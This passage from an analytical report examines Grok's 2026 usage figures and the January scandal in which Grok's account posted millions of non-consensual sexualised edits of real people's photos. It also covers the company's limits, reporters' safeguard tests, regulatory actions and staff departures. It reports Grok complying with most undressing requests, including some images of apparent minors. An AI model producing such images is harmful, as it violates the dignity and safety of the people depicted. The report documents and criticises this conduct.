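Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, so a token count measures how much work the model does rather than how many people use it. A few companies using Grok to write software could consume more tokens than a very large number of people asking it occasional questions. The tripling is evidence that some users found the new model useful, but it cannot show whether the app had regained the users it lost in the spring.

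By the third quarter, the AI division's revenue was almost useless as a guide to Grok's popularity, because it included income from computing leases and from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had bought. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that the division's revenue had nearly tripled again, to $7.56 billion. SpaceX's operating profit was $2.79 billion, of which Starlink contributed $2.37 billion, leaving about $420 million from the rocket and AI divisions combined. If the rocket business was still losing money, as it had been at the start of the year, the AI division had become profitable.

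The most recent public count of Grok's users was much older than these results. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) still used the figure for 31 March, taken before the April decline that Similarweb measured. SpaceX would have had good reason to publicise a sharply higher number, so its silence on the August call is evidence that Grok had not grown much by then. The evidence is weak, because SpaceX was already making far more money from renting out its data centres and had other things to tell investors about.

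## The image-editing surge in January and the limits that followed

In the weeks when Grok's downloads peaked, X users were asking it to undress people in photographs, mostly women who had not agreed to it. The connection with the surge in downloads is less direct than the dates suggest, because the public part of the scandal took place on X, where nobody needs the Grok app.

### How the feature worked and why it spread

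In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X and let anyone with an account use them, at first for free within daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). A user could press an edit button on another person's picture, or reply to a post and tag Grok's account, which posted the edited picture publicly in the same thread. Neither method required the consent of the person in the photograph.

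Programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years. Most were on niche websites or Telegram channels and took some effort or money to use, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). On X, Grok was free and required no skill, and every picture it edited showed other users what it would produce.

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters she had posted a photo of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw that strangers were asking Grok to undress her, and nearly naked versions of the picture were soon circulating on X. When she protested, copycats asked for more explicit ones.

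Most people who tagged Grok were replying to somebody else's post. Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris-based non-profit AI Forensics. About 95 per cent were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image. Of 20,000 pictures that Grok made during the same week, only 6 per cent showed public figures.

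Users had been making such requests since at least the spring of 2025, but the number of images surged after Musk joined in on 31 December. He shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that combined a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many in the same number of days. The trend was already growing in December, so Musk probably accelerated it rather than started it.

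### What the counts measured

Several groups counted the images during or soon after the surge, using very different methods. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an analysis by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, published its estimate later in January.

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
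|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, described by Google's Gemini model, with 100 checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Reuters | Public requests to Grok during ten minutes on 2 January | 102 requests to put people in bikinis |
| Oh, via Bloomberg Law | Images posted by Grok's account over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
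| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, via Conger and colleagues | A random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% were sexualised, or 3 million over 11 days |

The three large estimates are equivalent to hourly rates of 6,700 sexualised images for Oh, about 8,300 for the Times and about 11,400 for the Center. Some of the gap comes from definitions. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and included people in swimwear or underwear. The Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure.

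Oh's collection may have been incomplete. She classed 85 per cent of Grok's images as sexualised, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026). Her figures imply a total of about 7,900 images an hour, while the Times's count averages more than 20,000.

In the ten minutes Reuters examined, Grok fully complied with at least 21 of the 102 image-editing requests and partly complied with seven more. That period is too short to show the scale of the problem. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so later counts could easily have missed them.

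None of these counts measured whether the people in the pictures had consented. Some users, including Musk, shared pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud found that nearly all the replies came from someone other than the original poster, so most of the people shown had probably not consented.

The figures for children are particularly easy to misread. Bouchaud's 2 per cent, or about 400 pictures, covers everyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, however they were dressed. A manual check of those pictures found 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal clothing. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is scaled up from 101 in its sample. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center scaled its results up to a total of 4.6 million images. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the figure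 anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, even if the Center classified every picture correctly.

Bouchaud's rate would give about 7,000 sexualised pictures of children over the same 11 days. The Center's higher figure is probably the better guide, because Bouchaud's sample ended on 1 January, just as the surge began, and used a narrower definition.

*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) described more extreme images of children on a dark web forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok.

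Academic research has not settled which estimate is best. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) cites the figure of 3 million but does not test the counts for Grok. It studies how a community on the message board 4chan requests and supplies such images, using 3,661 discussion threads collected over 41 days.

The counts in the table cover only public posts on X. Grok Imagine, the image and video tool in the app and on the website, keeps its output private unless a user shares a link. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* described a cache of about 1,200 such links, archived since August 2025. About 800 still led to an image or video. Bouchaud reviewed these and judged that almost a tenth appeared to show very young people in sexual activity. People chose which links to share or archive, so that proportion cannot be applied to everything Imagine produced.

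Grok also made far more images in private than it posted publicly. SpaceX disclosed that its models made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026, according to Herald Business. That is about 330 million images a day, roughly 700 times the 490,000 or so that Grok's account on X posted daily at the height of the surge. SpaceX may count several versions of a picture from a single request, and most of the images may have been harmless, but nobody outside the company can check.

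### What each limit left open

The first limit appeared overnight between 8 and 9 January, when Grok's account began telling people who asked for pictures that they needed a paid subscription. Gold (2026) pointed out in *After 'digital undressing' criticism, Elon Musk's Grok limits some image generation* that this applied only to requests made to the account. Anyone could still use the edit button on X, and Grok's app and website still made images and videos for free.

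Paying users could also carry on as before, because the company had started charging for the feature rather than removing it. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The total number of images fell sharply.

X announced the second limit on 14 January, saying that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reported that X also promised to block all users from creating such pictures, but only in places where they were illegal.

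This limit worked reasonably well on X. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to under 10 per cent by 13–14 January. The drop came before or on the day of the announcement, so xAI had probably already tightened its filters, or the subscription requirement had changed who was making requests. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in other tight-fitting outfits.

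Elsewhere the limits worked badly. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the picture would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

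In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67 per cent, down from 82 per cent in the first round. The drop might reflect better filters, but with so few requests it could also be chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test does not show whether Grok would have refused it.

The third limit was the only one that ended free image-making in the app. Around 19 March, free users of Grok Imagine began to see a message asking them to subscribe. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* found dozens of complaints on X and Reddit, including from new accounts that could not make a single free image. Some paying customers also complained that xAI had cut their quotas by up to 80 per cent, to roughly ten videos every eight hours.

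xAI published no announcement. Grok's account blamed a glitch and high demand, but those replies came from the chatbot and are poor evidence of company policy. On 23 March, an xAI employee confirmed on X that Imagine would be for paying users only "in the near term", according to a post reproduced in LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026). The stated reason was user growth. Users suspected that lawsuits or a wish for more revenue had also played a part, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

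Charging for Imagine did not end the abuse. In April, NBC News found dozens of sexualised images of real women that users had posted on X during the previous month, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI under fire*. In June, WIRED checked hundreds of public links to material on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. When WIRED tried similar requests on other chatbots, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, while Gemini refused one and carried out another.

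In WIRED's review, researchers said that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation. The problem was smaller by June, though Grok was still more permissive than most of its rivals.

### Replies from Musk and the company

On 2 January, Musk responded to the trend with laughing emojis. The next day he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. This put responsibility on users, although Grok was making the pictures and posting them from its own account.

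Later in the month Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images made by Grok. He said Grok would refuse anything illegal, and that the company would fix the problem if "adversarial hacking" made it behave unexpectedly. His denial was narrower than the main accusations, since the Center's examples included children in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual poses. Hacking also does not explain the surge, because AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough.

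The company said very little. xAI answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies". X's safety team said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. After WIRED asked about the videos and images it had found in June, they disappeared from Grok's website, but SpaceXAI did not comment.

SpaceX was more open with investors. It warned in its share-sale filing that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried heightened risks, including exploitative and nonconsensual images. The company had also set aside $530 million for legal liabilities, which IBTimes UK linked to Grok.

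Tyler Johnston of the AI watchdog The Midas Project told Reuters that his group and others had warned xAI in writing in August 2025 that its image generator could easily become a tool for undressing people. Musk had meanwhile complained at an xAI meeting that Imagine's safeguards were too strict, according to Gold.

### Sexual content as a way to raise use

Former employees described these looser safeguards as part of a push for growth. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking.

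In the spring of 2025, xAI asked staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and disturbing material. Recruiters were to ask job candidates whether they were comfortable with such material. Several teams had previously skipped sexual content so that Grok would not learn to make it, but that rule had changed by the summer. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok carried out about 90 per cent of the requests to undress people that they saw.

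Musk was by then constantly in xAI's offices and was promoting a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Weeks after he arrived, xAI released Ani, an animated companion in a revealing dress. The Post obtained Ani's written instructions, which made the character jealous, possessive and sexually forward. Another companion was instructed to ask a new question or tell a new story whenever a conversation stalled.

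The documents support the former staff's complaints by showing that xAI designed its companions to keep people talking and used sexual attraction to do it. They don't show that anyone planned the wave of images undressing people on X, but the Post's sources described a company poorly prepared to prevent it. They said the AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025 and that safety staff at X struggled to work out whom at xAI to contact.

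Two former employees later told The Information that sexual material accounted for more than half of Grok's traffic, according to Herald Business. If so, it mattered far more to Grok's popularity than the scandal alone would suggest. But the figure is their estimate, and SpaceX's filing gave no breakdown that could confirm it. OpenAI was planning its own adult mode for ChatGPT at the time, as Kantrowitz noted.

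### How much of the January peak it explains

By Apptopia's estimate, Grok's daily downloads nearly doubled between late December and early January, as the images spread. Sensor Tower found that daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72 per cent higher than in the same part of December, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. Grok, which had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's list of free apps, rose into the top ten.

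But Grok's downloads were already rising. Mordi's *Grok app hits 47 million users in December 2025* cites Similarweb data showing that they rose by 11.7 per cent in December, to about 11 million. At the same rate, they would have reached about 12.3 million in January. Similarweb's estimate for January was about 16 million, so the existing trend accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase. If Grok's downloads had instead grown by about 13 per cent, as ChatGPT's did from December to January, the share would be almost the same.

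The remaining three quarters, or about 3.7 million downloads, is a reasonable upper limit for the effect of the image scandal on Similarweb's count, because other events in January may also have increased downloads. xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, Musk repeatedly promoted Grok's new model on X, and the app offered free short videos that many people liked for reasons unrelated to the scandal. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* (2026) described January as strong for AI apps in general.

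Grok also gained on its rivals, which a strong month for every chatbot cannot explain. Its share of daily US chatbot app users rose from 12 per cent in December to 15.2 per cent in January, according to the Apptopia data that Kantrowitz used. *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026), a Reuters report in The Financial Express, also used Apptopia data but gave a rise from 14 to 17.8 per cent. The levels don't match, perhaps because Apptopia defined the market differently, but the increases are similar.

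People could use Grok on X to undress someone in a photo without installing the app, so the scandal must have raised app downloads indirectly. Some people probably installed Grok because it was in the news. Others may have wanted the app's more explicit and private tools. After 9 January, some may have installed it because they could no longer get free pictures from Grok's account on X, but this cannot explain the start of the surge, which came before that limit. No published survey asked new users why they had installed the app, so the size of each group is unknown.

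The image scandal was probably the largest single cause of January's extra downloads, but it was not the main reason people used Grok. Similarweb already counted about 47 million monthly users in December, and the number rose to just over 60 million in January (Mordi, 2026, *Grok AI sees 29% user surge and 43% download jump*).

### Whether the limits explain the fall

Social Media Today suggested that interest in Grok shrank because X had restricted some functions to paying users. The timing fits the March limit much better than the January ones.

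| Period | Limits on making images | Estimated downloads of the Grok app |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | Free on X and in the app | About 500,000 a day (Apptopia) |
| Early January | Free on X and in the app until 9 January | Close to 1 million a day (Apptopia) |
| 1–19 January | Two limits, mainly on X | 72% above the same part of December (Sensor Tower) |
| All of January | App still free | More than 20 million (AppMagic) or about 16 million (Similarweb) |
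| February | App still free | – |
| March | App's image and video tool closed to free users from about the 19th | – |
| April | Closed to free users all month | 8.3 million (AppMagic) |

The first limit made the app more attractive relative to X because the app was still free, so the limit probably raised downloads if it affected them at all. The second should have made the app less useful to people who wanted to undress others in images, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still do so in the app after the announcement.

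The surge may have ended in January. If downloads were 72 per cent above December's level for the first 19 days but only about 45 per cent above it for the whole month, they must have been close to December's level in the last 12 days. This calculation combines figures from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and a small error in either could change the result. If the increase for the whole month was 55 per cent, for example, downloads in the last 12 days were still more than a quarter above December's level.

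If the calculation is roughly right, the rush faded within weeks as news coverage turned to other subjects and new examples stopped appearing on X. The January limits could have contributed by taking the pictures out of public view. But a return to normal does not explain why April's downloads were lower than December's, and neither do the temporary bans on Grok in several Asian countries, which had ended by early February.

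The March limit is a more likely cause of the fall in downloads. It removed one of the app's main attractions for people who did not want to pay, and April was the first full month without it. Daily app users and website visits also fell between March and April, which is consistent with this explanation because free users lost Imagine on the app and the website at about the same time.

Rivals were also improving. Mobidictum (2026) reported that Claude's monthly users rose by 88 per cent in March and that downloads of Meta AI jumped after Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, on 8 April. Both changes happened around the time of the March limit, so their effects on Grok's downloads cannot be separated from the limit's using monthly totals.

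xAI may have been willing to lose some of those downloads. India had nearly as many Grok downloads as the United States during the app's first year, but it brought in only 2 per cent of the revenue, according to Appfigures. Imagine was expensive to offer for free to people who were unlikely ever to subscribe, and combined revenue from Grok and X subscriptions grew in the quarter after the limit.

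## Country blocks and European investigations

Three Asian governments blocked Grok in January 2026, each for less than a month. The European investigations have lasted much longer, and the most important one was still undecided in December.

### The blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Meutya Hafid, Indonesia's minister of communication and digital affairs, said the government regarded nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access the next day. The Philippines followed on 16 January, relying on the Anti-Child Pornography Act of 2009 and the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012.

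The Philippines blocked Grok two days after X announced that the chatbot would no longer put real people in revealing clothing, so the announcement had evidently not satisfied the government. The government lifted the block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove specific tools that raised child safety concerns. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X said it had added further safety measures. Indonesia restored access on 1 February.

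Japan tried a milder approach. Its Cabinet Office called in X's local subsidiary on 9 January and raised the possibility of "administrative guidance", non-binding advice under a law that has no penalties. X had not replied a week later. The two governments that cut off access and later announced commitments had received them within 12 days.

It is less clear that the promises made much difference. In late January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks, Grok still fulfilled most of the Reuters reporters' requests for sexualised pictures. But X had promised to block such pictures only where they were illegal, so users in those countries may have seen more refusals than the reporters did.

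The dates largely rule out the three blocks as a cause of the fall in Grok's downloads from January to April, though the three countries' share of the total is a guess without download figures for each. All three blocks came in January, the month with the most downloads. They can only have lowered that month's total, which made the measured fall slightly smaller. By April, people in all three countries had been free to install Grok for at least two months.

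The blocks could still have done lasting damage if people switched permanently to another chatbot. If the three countries normally supplied a tenth of Grok's downloads (an invented figure) and half of those never came back, April's total would have been 5 per cent lower, a small part of the measured fall. The loss of revenue would have been smaller still if these countries, like India, brought in little revenue per download.

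### What the Digital Services Act requires of X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. X reports 115.1 million monthly users there.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, opened formal proceedings over Grok on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, including illegal images, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is also checking whether X sent it a special risk report before introducing any Grok function with a "critical impact" on the platform's risks. If X did not, improving its filters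 later would not undo the breach.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle is arguing for tough enforcement, but the omission of Grok is still hard to explain, because X had been adding Grok functions since 2024. The annual reports do not show whether X sent the Commission a separate report on the image tools.

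The proceedings concern Grok inside X, while the downloads that fell were of the separate phone app. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) describes both X and Grok as subject to the DSA, but the Commission's list of designated services includes X but not Grok. The list has included ChatGPT, as a very large search engine, since August 2026. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. If the Commission takes a similar view, X will find it harder to leave products out of its risk reports by treating them as separate.

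### What the Commission can do and how far it has got

The Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect premises, according to the press release reprinted by IT-Online. If X makes no meaningful changes, the Commission can impose interim measures during the investigation. It can also accept commitments from X or decide that X broke the law. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns a different case.

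The Commission had already sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, including some about antisemitic material that the chatbot had posted that year. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and giving researchers too little access to data. The January proceedings added to an investigation dating from 2023, which the Commission extended to cover X's plan to use Grok-based software to select the posts people see.

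The next public step came in July 2026, when the Commission accepted an action plan from X. Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) shows that the plan dealt with the breaches behind the earlier fine, not with the images. The European Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated on 6 November, includes no preliminary findings, interim measures or fine over Grok. Vergnolle was still treating the case as open on 3 December.

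Ten months without a result is not unusual. The same list includes three earlier cases that ended in fines:

| Case | Proceedings opened | Time to preliminary findings | Time to fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, first case | December 2023 | 7 months | 24 months | €120 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | 15 months | 28 months | €550 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | 9 months | 19 months | €200 million |
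| X, Grok case | January 2026 | None by 6 November, after 9 months | – | – |

If the Commission moves at the pace of the three earlier cases, a fine over Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028. Three cases are too few for a reliable forecast, but enough to show that the Commission's silence does not mean it has dropped the matter.

American pressure could still affect the outcome. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's court challenge to the €120 million fine, and that the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision. Vergnolle also describes intense pressure from Washington to scale back enforcement. Despite this pressure, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta, another American company, on 3 December.

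### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

The EU has since banned AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

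Grok was probably one of the reasons for the EU's ban on AI nudification apps. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The member states' governments added it in March 2026, two months after the surge on X, and the European Parliament added a similar one. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

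The deal that EU negotiators reached in May bans apps built for undressing people and also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A ban limited to those apps might not have covered Grok, which is a general chatbot. Under the deal, a company in SpaceXAI's position has to show that its safeguards are reasonable and cannot simply blame users for what they ask for.

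The EU ban on AI nudification tools may not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal. It covers images of a person's intimate body parts or of sexually explicit acts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), and much of what Grok posted in January showed people in bikinis or underwear. How regulators will treat such pictures may depend on the Commission's guidelines, whose draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

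Enforcement may also be uneven. National authorities share it with the EU's AI Office, and 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet fully enforced the Digital Services Act. Her objection is reasonable for X, where the existing duties were clear enough. The case for the ban is stronger for Grok's app and website, where WIRED found more graphic material than on X. The ban applies to an AI system wherever people use it, so a regulator does not first have to establish that the app is part of a social network.

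### Investigations in Ireland, France and Britain

By opening proceedings, the Commission took over enforcement of the Digital Services Act from national regulators for the suspected breaches. This did not affect enforcement of data protection or criminal law, which is why several European authorities have been investigating the same images.

Ireland matters most among them because X's EU company is based there. Its Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February 2026 under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so the inquiry covers whether X had a lawful basis for using such photographs, whether it built privacy protection into the tool and whether it assessed the risks beforehand. X could face two decisions about a missing or inadequate risk assessment, one under each law. Irish police had 244 investigations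 connected with Grok by 3 March, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material.

French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, calling them "manifestly illegal". On 3 February, investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The investigation had begun with allegations that X manipulated its algorithms and fraudulently extracted data, and prosecutors later extended it to Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. They summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation.

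In March, the French prosecutors also suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. The timing makes this conceivable, because the merger with SpaceX and the share sale were both approaching. But Musk controlled both companies in the merger, so he hardly needed January's traffic to justify the price. His posts on 31 December show that he joined in the trend, but not that he did so to raise a valuation.

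In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By then, Prime Minister Keir Starmer had said that all options were on the table, including a ban on X. The government announced that it would bring into force a law against using AI to create nonconsensual intimate images. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigations into X and xAI on 3 February. In June the Labour MP Jess Asato sued SpaceXAI, saying that people had used Grok to make fake sexualised images of her.

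### Cases in the United States and Canada

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company the next day over sexualised images of herself. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. They are asking for damages and an order to stop Grok from producing such images.

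Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image tools had broken Canadian privacy law, which went further than most regulators had by then. The finding can't have contributed to the fall in downloads that the Journal reported, because it came later.

### How an investigation can reduce use without a ban

Regulators can make a product less popular without banning it. The company may remove a popular feature, app stores may hesitate to offer the product, or businesses may choose a supplier with fewer legal problems. The evidence for these effects on Grok is uneven.

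The evidence that the blocks and investigations had an effect is strongest for the removal of features. X announced its limit on using Grok to undress real people in images on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking Grok. The Philippines and Malaysia then restored access in return for changes or promises of changes. Official pressure very probably contributed to these restrictions, though bad publicity and complaints from users also gave the company reason to make them.

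The March limit matters most for April's downloads, and the evidence that regulators caused it is much weaker. Free users began losing Grok Imagine three days after the Tennessee teenagers sued, while several countries were also investigating the company. But charging for the tool was only a partial legal precaution, because paying customers could still use it. A shortage of computing power or a wish for more subscribers explains the decision at least as well.

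The pressure on app stores is well documented, but there is no sign that it reduced downloads. On 15 January the Get Grok Gone campaign wrote to Apple and Google, accusing them of profiting from images that their own rules prohibited and demanding that they remove the app. AppGoblin was still recording millions of installations from Apple's store in June, so Apple does not appear to have carried out any private threat to remove Grok. Removal would have stopped almost all new iPhone downloads while it lasted, but a threat could have reduced them only by persuading xAI to restrict the app.

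That pressure may grow. On the day the EU's ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play and Apple's App Store how they stop people from downloading illegal nudification apps, and whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence. It sent similar questions to Google Search and Meta. None of the requests was specifically about Grok, but having to explain their safeguards to the Commission gives the stores more reason to check the image tools of general chatbots.

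Business use of Grok in ETR's survey was slightly higher in March 2026, two months after the scandal, than a year earlier. This is weak evidence against the idea that business buyers became more cautious. Grok might have gained more customers without the investigations, but the published results do not show whether legal risk deterred any companies.

The Commission's case probably had little direct effect on downloads. It opened on 26 January, when the rush to install Grok was already fading, and the Commission ordered no changes to the product. The case may have made the company more careful about its next restrictions, but the lawsuits and other investigations may have too, and their effects cannot be separated using monthly download totals.

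### Legal risk and SpaceX's shareholders

SpaceX's warning about Grok's "Spicy" mode showed that it treated the images as a financial risk when it sold shares to the public. The $530 million it had set aside for legal liabilities can't all be read as its estimate of what the images will cost, because the company faces other legal disputes. Cook and Chan describe one of these, a lawsuit by the NAACP and other groups over gas turbines that power an xAI data centre in Mississippi.

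Whether the $530 million set aside would be enough depends partly on whose turnover the Commission counts. The maximum fine is six per cent of turnover, which would be about $1.1 billion based on SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, or about $190 million based on the AI division's $3.2 billion. A fine in 2027 or 2028 would probably be based on a later year's revenue, which should be much higher now that SpaceX rents out computing power. The fine could also be below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

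The cost of private lawsuits is harder to estimate because so many people could sue. If each successful claim cost $10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, 53,000 claims would use up the whole $530 million. Grok posted far more than 53,000 sexualised images in January, but many people appeared in more than one, and most will never go to court.

The AI Act's maximum fine is higher than the Digital Services Act's. At seven per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, it would be about $1.3 billion. But the ban took effect almost eleven months after the surge, so the risk to shareholders comes from what Grok's tools produce from now on.

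## Who left SpaceXAI, how and why

The Information reported that more than 50 people left in the three and a half months after SpaceX bought xAI. Its reporter, Theo Wayt, got the number from several people who knew about the moves. It includes layoffs, firings and resignations but excludes xAI's co-founders, all of whom except Musk had also left.

### How large the loss was

*SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* (Ashraf, 2026), a summary of The Information's article, reports that Meta hired at least 11 researchers and engineers from the company after February, and that Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, hired at least seven. Anthropic hired at least two former xAI employees during the year. Together, the three companies hired about 20 people, or two fifths of those who left. Others joined different AI labs or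 started companies, but most destinations are not public.

Nobody has published how many of the 50 resigned. If most of them did, the company was losing people it wanted to keep. The departures could instead have been a deliberate clear-out if Musk's managers dismissed most of them. That might still have been a mistake, but it would be much weaker evidence of what the staff thought of Grok.

xAI had about 200 researchers in late 2025, according to Ashraf. Fifty departures from a group of 200 is a quarter of it in about 14 weeks, and at that pace the lab would lose nearly two thirds of its researchers in a year. This is probably too high, because the 50 include engineers and the 200 may not. If only half of those who left were researchers, the loss over the 14 weeks was one in eight, equivalent to about 39 per cent a year.

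The share of the workforce that left understates the loss. The 50 departures The Information counted in the spring equal about 4 per cent of the more than 1,200 people xAI employed in 2025, but most of those employees were not researchers. In September 2025, xAI laid off 500 people who labelled and checked training data, without losing the people who designed its models.

The reports on xAI give no departure rates for rival labs, so they don't show whether its losses over 14 weeks were unusual. But xAI was not the only lab losing founders. Thinking Machines, which was recruiting from xAI, was losing its own founding members to OpenAI and Meta. In January 2026, OpenAI hired two of the start-up's co-founders and another member of its founding team, according to Fortune (2026). By April, Meta had hired five of its founding members, The Next Web (2026) reported.

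In February, Nolan (2026) wrote in *X-odus* that high turnover had become common in the industry but that the scale of xAI's exits was unusual. The case that the scale was unusual became much stronger in the three months before The Information's count.

The more important departures included the heads of the teams working on coding, Grok's voice product and world models (AI systems that learn to predict how a scene will change), who all left in early May. The pre-training team shrank to a handful of people after its lead, Juntang Zhuang, left, according to Briefs, a newsletter that also drew on The Information. The percentage of the team that left can't be calculated without its earlier size. A pre-training run ties up an enormous amount of expensive hardware, so losing even a few people who know how to avoid wasting a run can badly hurt a lab.

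### The exits in order

xAI's co-founders left slowly at first and then almost all at once. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported the last two exits on 28 March. Some articles count 12 founders because they include Musk.

| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left | Reported reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
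| Christian Szegedy | Research | February 2025 | – |
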